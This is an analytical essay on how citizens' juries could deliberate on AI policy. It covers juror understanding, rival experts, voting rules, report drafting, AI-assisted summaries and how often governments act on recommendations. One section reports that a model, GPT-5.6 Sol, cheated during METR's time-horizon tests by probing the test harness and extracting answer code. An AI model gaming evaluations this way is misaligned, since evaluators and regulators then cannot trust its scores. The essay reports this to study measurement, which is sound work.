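The British researchers recorded the jurors' votes and reasons but didn't test their knowledge. An Australian jury provides some numerical evidence, though it is weak. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors were drawn from 109 eligible volunteers who answered random invitations to 6,000 households. They watched four expert videos and questioned the experts online for two weeks, then met for three days in Sydney. Two missed the meeting because they were ill.

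*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11 percent to 86 percent, or roughly from three people to 24. But people who have spent at least 24 hours on a subject will usually feel that they know it, even if they have misunderstood something. Three of the four evaluators had also helped run the jury. The evaluators found many places in the transcripts where jurors used the evidence, but couldn't tell whether every juror did, or whether jurors had overlooked evidence that mattered. Nearly a third of the jurors said they hadn't had enough time.

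Deliberative polls provide better evidence because their organisers ask factual questions. The first poll was about crime and took place in Manchester in 1994. James Fishkin and his colleagues gave participants the same quiz before and after the event, and participants got more answers right the second time. Later polls have repeatedly had the same result. This shows that lay people do learn, but a quiz about crime and prisons is easier than a question about what an AI test measures.

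Since 2010, Oregon has set lay panels a harder task than answering multiple-choice questions. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters spend several days studying a proposal that is due for a referendum. They question supporters and opponents, who compete to win them over, and write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues evaluated the panels and judged the statements largely accurate. In survey experiments, voters who had read a statement knew more about the proposal than those who hadn't. However, the Oregon panels mostly deal with subjects such as taxes and prison sentences, where panelists can check claims against public records. No such records exist for many claims about frontier AI.

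The organisers of a jury on AI could measure jurors' understanding with a short test that experts from both sides have approved. One question might be whether a system with 96 percent accuracy can miss every stroke. The answer is yes, because if only 4 in 100 patients have had a stroke, a system that tells everyone they are fine will be right 96 times out of 100. Jurors who get this wrong should hear the explanation again before they vote on an accuracy standard. The organisers should publish the scores with the jury's report.

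### Weighing rival experts

Jurors can't repeat an expert's experiments, so they have to judge partly by other signs. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel studied this in 1996 with a mock trial about whether chemicals had made a worker ill. When the scientist testified in simple language, his qualifications made little difference to the mock jurors. When he used complicated language, they found him more convincing if he had impressive qualifications. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans later interviewed people who had served on civil juries and found that they also considered the content and clarity of the testimony and the expert's possible motives.

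When jurors can't follow a technical argument, they judge it by the expert's qualifications instead. This is a reasonable shortcut if one side has the better scientists, but it fails for frontier AI, because winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Organisers can reduce the problem by making witnesses speak plainly. They can also point jurors to better signs that need no technical training, such as whether the expert answers the other side's best argument and whether the expert's earlier predictions have come true.

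Jurors on a frontier AI panel may have to decide between two specialists who disagree about a fact, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. Neither the British nor the Australian jurors faced this version of the task, which is the hardest. The two British advocates disagreed about whether accuracy or explanation should come first, which is largely a question of values. The four Australian experts reviewed drafts of one another's presentations, which probably removed mistakes but may also have removed disagreements.

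Researchers could test jurors on a dispute that has been settled. They could take forecasts that rival experts made in 2023 about what AI models could do by 2025, remove the names, and let jurors question people who present each case. If juries backed the more accurate forecaster much more than half the time, commissioners would have some reason to trust them with an unsettled dispute. If they didn't, commissioners should keep such disputes out of the jury's remit, or ask jurors what to do while the experts disagree.

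### Seeing the value choice inside a measurement

The British jurors were good at asking what an accuracy figure left out. In the kidney scenario, they noticed that hospitals only have results for patients who were well enough to receive a transplant. A system trained on those records has little data on sicker patients who might also benefit. In recruitment, a juror pointed out that a system trained on a company's past choices might favour high flyers and ignore honesty and attitude. Another juror cared less about accuracy in criminal justice because the data were so subjective.

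These are good criticisms. A system that is "95 percent accurate" at finding suitable employees agrees 95 percent of the time with someone's earlier judgment of who is suitable. Specialists know this too, but people who use a measure every day can forget that someone chose it.

The jurors paid less attention to how mistakes are distributed. A system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases is 95 percent accurate overall, but if all the errors fall on a minority of 100 people, it is wrong about half of that minority. The jurors discussed bias, but they were given only a single accuracy figure for each of the three systems they had to choose from. Whoever designs the options can hide a value choice in them that even alert jurors can't vote on.

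In Australia, one juror objected to a recommendation to make varied datasets compulsory, arguing that a specialised dataset sometimes serves a minority better. The other jurors also wanted minorities to benefit, so the disagreement was about how a technical requirement would work in practice. The jury kept the recommendation, and Carter and colleagues recorded the objection.

### Setting a rule

The Australian jurors agreed on 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. They wanted a national charter for AI in health care, an independent body to make decisions under it, training for clinicians and continuing evaluation of the systems in use. An Irish jury of 24 people, which sat from September to December 2024, made 25 recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that it called for a regulator with the power to license AI in health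 care and penalise breaches, and for a separate commissioner to handle complaints. The jurors also supported early use of high-quality tools where the risk is low and humans monitor them, according to LBC's *Citizens’ jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI*.

These panels showed that lay people can design institutions and divide up responsibilities, but they said less about where to set thresholds. A regulator that licenses diagnostic software has to decide how many missed tumours are too many, and a demand that benefits outweigh harms leaves that decision to the regulator's staff. The British juries were much more precise because the organisers had given them three packages that included numbers. Jurors can probably set a threshold if someone works out the consequences of several options for them, but they are unlikely to invent one in the last hours of a meeting.

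Jurors may also write rules that go beyond what they have studied. The Australian jury's question and evidence concerned screening and diagnosis, but many of its recommendations cover AI in health care generally. Carter and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that different case studies might have led to different judgements. A demand for independent evaluation of AI that reads scans also makes sense for other uses, but a rule about consent may not. Before the final vote, specialists can tell jurors which recommendations the evidence doesn't cover.

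### Are many jurors wiser than one?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that people still use to defend juries. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror. As jurors are added, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%.

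With 25 jurors, a correct majority needs at least 13 correct votes. If each juror is right with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* correct votes is C(25, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(25 − *k*), where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people out of 25. The chance of a correct majority is the sum of these values for *k* from 13 to 25. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, that chance is about 85 percent with 25 jurors and about 98 percent with 101.

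The theorem also implies that a jury does worse than a single juror when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and that adding jurors makes the result worse. If each juror is right only 45 percent of the time, because the question is misleading or a common intuition is wrong, a jury of 25 reaches a correct majority about 31 percent of the time, and a jury of 101 about 16 percent.

Real jurors also don't judge independently, because they read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses. Suppose the briefing has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of containing a serious mistake. Each juror is right 70 percent of the time if it is sound, but only 20 percent of the time if it contains the mistake. On average each juror is still right 60 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a majority of 25 is now right about 79 percent of the time instead of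 85, and even a jury of 1,001 can't do better than about 80 percent, because adding jurors doesn't help when the briefing misleads most of them.

Discussion makes jurors' judgments even less independent. It can still make each juror more likely to be right, if they correct one another's errors, but it means that the theorem can't support a jury that deliberates for days. Taken literally, the theorem favours keeping jurors apart. It also shows why near-unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. In Australia a recommendation needed 24 votes, and 28 people took part in the final deliberations. If they had judged independently and each had been right 60 percent of the time, 24 or more would have voted for the correct answer only about 0.3 percent of the time. Agreement on that scale usually means that the question was easy, or that the jurors shared the same values or had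 persuaded one another.

The theorem doesn't apply to the value questions that suit juries best, such as how many false alarms are worth one detected stroke. It requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the jurors think, and these questions don't have one.

### Diversity and ability

Another argument for juries relies on differences between their members. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a computer model in which problem-solvers look for the highest number on a large circle of random numbers. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 12, and moves forward whenever one of those steps leads to a higher number. When none does, the solver is stuck and a teammate continues from the same place. On average, teams picked at random found slightly higher numbers than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and got stuck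 in the same places.

Hélène Landemore built on this result in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She argues that nobody knows in advance which perspectives a political problem will require, so it is safer to include many different people than to select the cleverest. A lottery is a practical way to include them.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem accompanying the model adds almost nothing to its assumptions. It assumes that whenever the group is stuck short of the best answer, someone in the pool can improve on it, so a sufficiently large and varied team is bound to find that answer. In 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that because the numbers on the circle are random, skill on one circle is little use on the next, and the "best" solvers are hardly experts. When they made neighbouring numbers resemble each other, so that skill carried over, the team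 of the best solvers could beat the random one.

The model also leaves out the main difficulties of a jury on AI. It assumes that all solvers are looking for the highest number and can recognise a higher one. Jurors disagree about what counts as an improvement, and they often can't tell whether a technical proposal is better than the previous one. For example, ten people who can't read code won't find a bug by combining their perspectives, even if their backgrounds differ.

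It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a varied group notices things about people's lives that a uniform group would miss. HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from one of the Manchester researchers' institutions, records that the British jurors began with fears about lost jobs, hacking and robots taking over. As they talked, they realised that AI was already deciding who got loans, and one of them worked in banking. That juror's knowledge helps to explain what a rule would affect, but doesn't make the group better than engineers at engineering. Since a jury hears from specialists, it needs to add to what they know rather than outperform them.

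### One model, three time horizons

A measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI presented as its flagship model in July 2026, would test a jury on all four tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the model's "time horizon" on software tasks, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that a model succeeds on half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test the result. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends on how it scores such attempts:

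| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts, for example, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

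Jurors could understand this much in an hour or two. They would have to learn that a model with an 11-hour horizon fails half the time on 11-hour jobs. They would also have to learn that the horizon isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. They wouldn't need statistics to see that the middle estimate is nearly useless, because its interval runs from less than two days' work to more than five years' work (at 2,000 hours a year).

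METR nevertheless concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Jurors should ask how independent these two opinions are. METR relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Jurors can weigh these facts as well as an engineer can, and might reasonably ask for a third opinion, but they can't determine whether OpenAI's scores were right.

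How to score cheating is a value choice. Counting it as failure gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do, so this scoring is the most reassuring to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, even though it sounds strict. A company that wants a model to do honest work should prefer it, because the company can't use a stolen answer. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do if it ignored its instructions has reason to look at the higher scores that come from counting cheating as success, since some kinds of cheating take skill. But a model that finds the answer sheet hasn't shown that it could solve the problem. Jurors can decide what the regulator needs the score for. Specialists then have to find out how much ability the cheating reveals, for instance by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again.

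Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the line on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. A jury couldn't say on which side the model belongs, but it could decide what should happen when defensible estimates fall on both sides of a legal threshold. It could choose whether the developer may go ahead, must apply the safeguards until there is a better measurement, or must wait for a fixed period while outside testers repeat the work. It could also decide who pays for the new tests. The developer is the obvious candidate because its model cheated, but METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the testers may bear some responsibility.

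### Do the experts have to agree first?

An opponent of juries could object that whether to restrict a model depends on what it can do, so jurors can't sensibly answer that value question while experts still disagree about whether the figure is 11 hours or 270.

Jurors' values can determine whether a disagreement between experts affects the decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 2 percent and another at 30 percent. If the jurors think releasing a dangerous model is as bad as holding back a safe one, the model should be held back only if the chance is above 50 percent, so both experts' figures lead to release. If they think it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent, and both figures lead to holding the model back. The disagreement matters only if the jurors think releasing a dangerous model is between about 2.3 and 49 times as bad. A government that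 waits for the experts to agree may spend years settling a dispute that doesn't affect the decision, and in the meantime it will be weighing the two mistakes against each other without having discussed how.

The objection is stronger when experts disagree about which options exist. The British juries had to choose between accuracy and explanation, but that choice was unnecessary if specialists can build a system that offers both. The organisers could have reduced this problem by adding a fourth system that was 95 percent accurate and fully explained but cost more or took longer to build. The votes would then have shown how willing jurors were to accept the extra cost or delay to get an explanation without losing accuracy.

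Asking jurors for a separate answer to each version of the facts can also require too many votes. One dispute with three possible outcomes requires three votes on every rule, and two such disputes require nine. Few jurors will think as carefully about the ninth vote as about the first. Before the jury meets, the experts should therefore agree on two or three versions of the facts that they all consider possible, and name any option whose existence they dispute.

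## Writing the report and voting on it

A government can act only on what a jury has written down. In the last days, jurors have to turn dozens of half-formed ideas into a text that most jurors accept and that an official can carry out. These aims conflict because jurors agree more easily on vague wording, which is harder for an official to carry out.

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian non-profit that runs citizens' juries, wrote the handbook *Enabling National Initiatives to Take Democracy Beyond Elections* (2018) with the United Nations Democracy Fund. In the handbook's detailed protocol, jurors collect ideas, group them, draft in small groups, get outside comments, redraft, vote and hand over the report. Other organisers have handled each step differently.

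### Collecting and grouping ideas

According to the handbook, facilitators should start broadly, encourage disagreement and announce clearly when the last chance to add an idea has come. Jurors then sort the ideas into themes themselves. This matters because a staff member who put a proposal to ban the largest models under "miscellaneous" would probably prevent its adoption, even without meaning to.

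In the Swiss assembly on AI, 40 people began with open discussion and used a preference vote to help them arrive at eight groups of issues in the first weekend. On the third day they merged some groups and dropped one as a separate theme, leaving five. The shorter list gave them time to work on each theme, but they had to make the cuts before anyone had tried to write a proposal, which is often when people discover whether an idea works.

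Some juries start with a list of options. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, describes citizens' juries as panels that consider a set of alternatives and choose the most attractive one. The two British juries on explaining AI decisions worked in much the same way. A regulator can compare votes on fixed options, but jurors can't choose an option that isn't on the list.

 

Organisers can combine the two by having jurors write down their own ideas before seeing the options that experts have prepared. Jurors then add whatever is missing to the list and compare the options' costs and drawbacks.

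### Who holds the pen

In the newDemocracy handbook's process, jurors write the whole report in small groups, and facilitators don't even take notes for them. The Jefferson Center also has jurors give their final recommendations in their own words. To keep the groups' texts consistent, the handbook suggests three headings: a recommendation of about two lines, a longer rationale, and the evidence behind it. For example, a group working on frontier AI might recommend that developers send the regulator their safety test results before a release. Its rationale might be that outsiders can't otherwise check a company's claims, and for evidence it might cite the witness who described the tests.

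First attempts are usually rough, so the handbook suggests about three rounds of writing, with breaks for jurors to read one another's drafts. It also suggests moving jurors between groups so that a few enthusiasts don't control a chapter. Short juries may not have time for all this. The Swiss participants settled their objectives on the third day, then drafted, debated and approved all their proposals on the fourth.

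Staff can write the report faster and more clearly than jurors can. In Dienel's planning cells, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute, the organisers compare the conclusions of the parallel groups, compile them into a single citizens' report and clear it with the participants. Somebody has to combine the conclusions when several panels work on the same question, since no panel has heard the others' discussions. But a tired juror who gets a polished text will correct an obvious mistake and may not notice that a demand is missing. With a single jury of two dozen people, the jurors should write the recommendations and staff should only point out unclear passages.

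Oregon's panels instead write a one-page statement for voters. It sets out the findings that a large majority of the panelists consider reliable, along with the best arguments for and against the ballot proposal. The page limit forces them to choose what matters. A jury on AI could put a similar page at the front of its report, because a minister is more likely to read one page than a forty-page report.

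### Comments from experts and officials

The handbook suggests showing the draft to the decision-maker, but only if the jurors ask or agree. Officials then explain how they interpret each recommendation, what it would cost and whether they have the power to carry it out.

An official may call a proposal "unfeasible" when the ministry merely dislikes it. Comments should therefore be in writing, with reasons, and the published report should show what the jurors changed afterwards. On a jury about frontier AI, a supporter and an opponent of new rules should comment on the same draft. Otherwise, the ministry will decide what counts as possible. The Belgian AI panel heard experts' criticism of its draft on the morning of the second-to-last day, which left the members a day and a half to decide what to accept.

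Lawyers can go further and write the rule itself. At the French climate convention, a committee of legal experts turned members' proposals into legal wording. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulations, all of which require such wording. But legal drafting involves choices that lay people can easily miss. Suppose jurors write that developers must report serious incidents immediately, and a lawyer changes this to "within 72 hours of becoming aware". The new version is enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to delay finding out about incidents. Jurors should see the two versions side by side, with an explanation of any case where the results would differ.

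### What a supermajority does

Jurors can seek consensus, let a simple majority decide, or require a supermajority. *The Role of Voting in Citizens' Juries* (Carson and Schecter, 2019) argues that juries should delay any vote as long as possible, because an early vote makes people defend the side they have picked and tempts the majority to stop listening. Instead, it suggests asking opponents what would have to change in the text for them to accept it. If that fails, the newDemocracy Foundation, where Carson was research director, usually requires 80 percent support.

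With 24 jurors, an 80 percent threshold works out to 19.2 votes, so a proposal needs 20 and five opponents can block it. The table shows how often a proposal would pass if each juror independently backed it with the same probability.

| Probability that each juror backs the proposal | Simple majority (13 votes) | Two thirds (16 votes) | 80 percent (20 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 33% | 1% |
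| 70% | 97% | 73% | 11% |
| 80% | More than 99% | 96% | 46% |
| 90% | More than 99% | More than 99% | 91% |

If each juror has a 70 percent chance of backing a proposal, it almost always wins a simple majority but reaches 20 votes only about 11 percent of the time. Even at an 80 percent chance, it falls short of 20 votes more often than not.

These figures describe a vote in which no juror has persuaded another, but real jurors talk to each other and can change the text. Carson and Schecter report that groups which seem evenly split can often reach 90 to 100 percent agreement if they keep looking for common ground. This claim is based on the foundation's own experience, and they acknowledge that there has been little research on voting in such panels.

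Jurors may also agree on a recommendation only because it is vague. All 24 may vote for "appropriate safeguards" while each has different safeguards in mind. A facilitator can check for this before the vote by describing a case, such as a model that experts think has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and asking each juror to write down whether the recommendation would allow its release. If half write yes and half write no, they haven't yet agreed on what the recommendation allows.

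A high threshold also favours leaving things as they are. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 voted on the constitution's restrictions on abortion in secret ballots, each decided by a simple majority. In the first, 87 percent said that the existing article should not stay in full. In later ballots, 56 percent preferred to replace or amend the article rather than delete it, 57 percent wanted the constitution to let parliament legislate, and 64 percent said that abortion without restriction as to reasons should be lawful. Some specific grounds had far more support. About 99 percent would allow abortion where there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, and about 89 percent would allow it after rape. Under an 80 percent rule, the first result and grounds such as these would have passed, but the government would not have learned that a majority wanted to go further.

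For frontier AI, the status quo may be that developers release models with no outside check. A 17 to 7 jury vote for such a check is important information for the government, and the report should include it even though it falls short of an 80 percent threshold. The jury can reserve the word "recommendation" for proposals with at least 20 votes and still publish the count for every proposal that reached a final vote.

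Organisers also have to decide in advance what the percentage refers to. If two of 24 jurors are absent and two abstain, 16 votes are 80 percent of those cast but only 67 percent of the jury.

### What the ballot asks

The handbook's test is "can I live with this recommendation?", which is easier to pass than "do I support it?". Suppose that 11 of 24 jurors want a release to go ahead when the evidence is unclear, eight want it to wait and five want it to go ahead with restrictions. No option has a majority, but 21 jurors might be able to live with restrictions. That would make restrictions the best candidate for a common position, even though the fewest jurors chose them first. The report should then state that 21 jurors accepted restrictions, because a minister who reads that they "supported" them will overestimate their enthusiasm.

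The handbook proposes a show of hands on each recommendation, which is quick and lets opponents explain immediately which word they object to. A year later, Carson and Schecter favoured secret ballots, which reduce pressure to conform. They cite the Irish Constitutional Convention, where secrecy protected the politicians, who made up a third of the members, from criticism by their parties and the media. A juror on an AI panel may work in the industry or may not want to be the only person holding up the group. The best arrangement is a show of hands while the text can still change, followed by a secret final vote.

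### One vote or many

Voting on each proposal separately shows which ones have support, but the results may contradict each other. Suppose 24 jurors vote on three statements: a public body should test frontier models, developers should not pay for the tests, and there should be no new public spending. Eight jurors want public tests funded by taxpayers. Another eight want public tests funded by developers. The last eight oppose both kinds of funding, so they oppose public tests. Each juror's views are consistent, yet all three statements pass by 16 votes to 8, and the jury ends up recommending public tests while rejecting both ways to fund them.

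Under an 80 percent rule, all three statements would have failed, leaving the report consistent but empty. A better solution is to look for contradictions before the final ballot and vote on complete packages, such as public tests together with a fee for developers.

A single vote on the whole report avoids contradictions if the text is coherent, but it forces jurors to accept proposals they dislike to keep the ones they support. As a compromise, the French climate convention voted on groups of related measures. Its members rejected a shorter working week and approved almost everything else. This shows they were willing to reject proposals, but a vote on a group doesn't show how much support each measure would have had on its own.

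The same problem affects the Belgian AI panel. Its members voted separately on whether to include each of nine messages in the report, and nearly all of them approved each one, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union. The message on economic power combined criticism of monopolies with a universal basic income. A member who agreed with the criticism but opposed a basic income had only one vote to cast on both, so the near-unanimity isn't evidence that Belgians who study AI come to favour a basic income.

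### Printing the disagreement

A minority report lets jurors explain why they disagree or what they would have preferred. The newDemocracy handbook requires each one to have the support of at least 10 percent of the panel, which means three people on a jury of 24. This keeps one determined juror from filling the report with private opinions.

The handbook uses "minority report" for any proposal that falls short of the threshold. Under an 80 percent rule, a proposal backed by 19 of 24 jurors (79 percent) would therefore appear in a minority report. The jury should list such proposals separately as "majority support, below the threshold" and use "minority report" only for the views of the smaller side.

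The Belgian report gives the reasons for some abstentions and votes against, but not the vote counts. One member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage, arguing that this would mainly punish research and that it is hard to say whether the user or the developer is the polluter. A civil servant could use that objection to improve the proposal. Another member agreed with the content of a proposal on human control over AI but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. A vote count alone would not have revealed this problem with the process. Readers need both the counts and the reasons, because an objection from one member deserves a different reply than the same objection from 15.

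### Handing it over

According to the handbook, the jurors should choose up to three members to present the report to the decision-maker. They should also write a short introduction that a member of the public with no background could follow, covering who wrote the report, what the question was, who they heard from and how they reached agreement.

How specific a recommendation is affects how a government can reply. A jury in Geelong, Australia, proposed a council of 11 members from four wards and said how many each ward should elect. The state government could reply with a plain "support" and a promise to draft a bill before the next council election. When the jury asked for a limit on residents per councillor without naming a number, the government supported the idea "in principle" and referred it to a review. These two examples show that a precise request is harder to answer vaguely, but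 they don't establish that precision leads to adoption.

CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, recommends inviting jurors back after the ceremony to discuss in public how the authorities have handled their proposals. The handbook advises setting the date before the jury disbands, so that members can keep it free.

### Three AI reports compared

The Belgian, Swiss and British panels on AI chose very different forms for their reports. Each Belgian message has an observation, a key message and a longer vision, and most add "avenues to explore". This gives readers the reasoning, but makes it hard to tell a demand from a passing thought. For example, a government could follow the advice to "explore the development of an eco-label" without ever creating one.

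The Swiss report, from the EPFL AI Center, is easier to use. It presents five issues, each with two objectives and separate proposals for society and for policymakers. The organisers edited the proposals on a large screen in front of the participants, who settled disagreements by voting. The organisers did not change the wording after it was approved. The participants approved only the French text. The stated total is 20 proposals, but the English version lists 19 because the fifth issue has only one addressed to society.

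Some of the Swiss proposals name an institution, such as a new federal office for AI. Others leave difficult decisions open. For example, "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI" does not specify who would decide that AI had caused the losses or how high the tax should be. None of the proposals has a deadline.

The grid may also have excluded ideas that didn't fit it. The report's preamble, which summarises participants' closing remarks, calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. This is the closest the report comes to frontier AI safety, but the proposals include no such limit. Legislators who read only the proposals will miss it, and the preamble doesn't show how many participants agreed.

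The British People's Panel on AI produced a short numbered list, which Davies published. It is the most readable of the three and sounds most like people talking, but its first recommendation, for a global governing body, leaves nearly every practical question unanswered.

### Rewriting a vague recommendation

The panel wanted a body that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments. A version that a British government could carry out might read:

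> Within twelve months of receiving this report, the Foreign Secretary should submit a draft resolution to the United Nations General Assembly to open negotiations on a frontier AI treaty. The draft should propose a governing body in which governments, independent experts and citizens chosen by lot each hold a third of the votes. This recommendation is complete when the government has submitted and published the draft. If the Assembly rejects it, the Foreign Secretary should tell Parliament within three months what the government will do instead.

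The rewrite specifies who must act (the Foreign Secretary), the legal instrument (a resolution leading to a treaty), a deadline and a test of completion. A journalist could check after a year whether the government had carried it out. The test covers only what Britain controls, which is also a weakness, because a government could pass it by submitting a draft it knew would fail.

The new version also contains decisions that the original wording doesn't settle:

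| In the original | What the rewrite decides | What members might have preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "Global" | All United Nations members negotiate | A few willing countries start and others join later |
| "Governing" | A treaty makes the rules binding | The body sets voluntary standards |
| "AI" | Only frontier AI | All AI, including software used in hiring or welfare |
| "Bring together" | Citizens hold a third of the votes | Citizens advise and governments decide |

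A member who wanted protection from unfair hiring software would find that the rewrite no longer covered it. The newDemocracy handbook warns against this kind of precision for another reason, which is that circumstances may change. It advises jurors to state what they intend and why, and to leave the method flexible. This is good advice for a technology that changes quickly, but an official who dislikes the intention can use the same flexibility to do very little.

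Jurors can avoid most of the problem by separating the result they want from the method of achieving it. The recommendation states the result, and a note below it gives one possible method, with a deadline. The government may choose another method if it explains how that would produce the same result. If staff or lawyers write the note, the jurors should go through the choices in it one by one and vote again. If the jurors can no longer meet, the note should name whoever wrote it.

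### Letting AI help with the drafting

Language models can summarise hours of discussion in minutes, which is tempting for organisers who have one night to prepare a draft. The Belgian organisers tested this on some of their panel's discussions. A laptop in the middle of the table recorded some groups so badly that software couldn't transcribe them, but individual microphones worked well. The organisers then gave transcripts of about 15 pages to GPT-4-32k, an OpenAI model, and asked it to identify the themes, extract the arguments on each side and write a conclusion.

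The summaries were largely consistent with the facilitators' notes, with details missing in a few cases. Comparing the two is a weak test of fairness, because if a facilitator and the model both left out a quiet member's objection, the summary would still match the notes. The members are the best judges of whether a summary reports what they said.

In the best-known experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that did more than write summaries. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model produced several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the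 group the leading statements. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and group members' views were closer together afterwards. The revised statements also incorporated the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's opinion. However, 56 percent is a modest lead, and the human mediators weren't professional facilitators. Participants also didn't have to question witnesses or write a law. A system designed to find the statement most people will endorse may produce a vague one, and vagueness is already the main temptation for a jury.

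Later work has focused on whether such summaries are fair. Researchers used DeliberationBank, a 2025 collection of opinions from about 3,000 people, to test 18 language models and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that people know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary of a political debate. A good summary would have to reflect all the opinions in the debate, and a grammatically correct one may still leave some out. Reber helps direct a French research project that will assess language models against democratic principles, with political bias as its central concern. AI companies are among the project's partners, so people without that connection will need to check its findings.

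The Swiss participants avoided the problem by deliberating without AI, and said so in their report. A jury on frontier AI has a strong case for doing the same, because the company that makes its drafting tool may have to obey the rules the jury writes. The Belgian members named OpenAI as an example of concentrated power while the organisers were testing one of OpenAI's models on their discussions. Google, which owns DeepMind, has the same conflict of interest.

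A company's AI tool could affect the text even if the company didn't deliberately bias it. A model trained to sound balanced might change "must prove" to "should assess", and a juror reading the new sentence at the end of a long day might not object. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

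Using models from two rival companies would expose some differences, but the rivals may share an interest in light regulation. Running a model on the organisers' own computers protects the recordings, though a company with a stake in the rules may have trained that model too. Using a model is safest after the jurors have written their draft. It can then look for contradictions, flag undefined terms and suggest simpler wording, with every change visible and the jurors free to refuse it. The organisers should publish the model's instructions and suggestions so that readers can check whether a "must" became a "should" and who agreed to the change.

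## How often governments act on juries' recommendations in other fields

Nobody keeps a full record of what governments do with juries' recommendations. The two most careful counts suggest that authorities carry out between a fifth and just over a third of proposals as written, and another third to a half in altered form. One count covers Spanish towns, where most of the proposals didn't come from juries, and the other covers a single French assembly, so neither gives a reliable base rate for a jury on AI. Higher figures tend to come from organisations that assessed their own work or had no information on most panels.

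### The available counts

The most quoted figures come from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which covers panels that met for at least one full day. The OECD had data on nearly 300 panels but knew what had happened to the recommendations of only 55. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 percent of those 55 cases, all of them in 36 percent, and none in 11 percent.

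The 76 percent is the share of panels that had more than half of their proposals carried out, so a government that carried out 11 of 20 proposals counts as much as one that carried out 19. The missing data are a bigger problem, because an authority that has acted on a report has a reason to announce it, while an organiser who sees nothing happen may stop checking. Including the panels without data would lower the share to about 15 percent if none of them had more than half of their proposals carried out, and raise it to about 95 percent if all of them did.

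In *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their cases before finding out what had happened. They selected up to 20 proposals from each of 39 local participation processes that took place in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid from 2007 to 2011. In 2014 they checked documents and held 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. If a council had accepted a proposal but then done nothing, they counted it as not implemented.

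The researchers determined what happened to 571 proposals. Councils had carried out 35 percent in full and about 31 percent in part or with significant changes, and rejected or dropped about 31 percent. (The published figures add up to 97 percent.) The researchers left out another 40 proposals because key informants contradicted each other, and nine processes because the town wouldn't cooperate. If each of those nine processes had produced a typical number of proposals, and none of these or the 40 had been carried out, the share carried out in full would still be about 27 percent.

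Font and colleagues acknowledge two other reasons the true figure could be lower. The worst-run processes left no trace online, so they were unlikely to enter the sample, and local officials supplied much of the information about their own councils.

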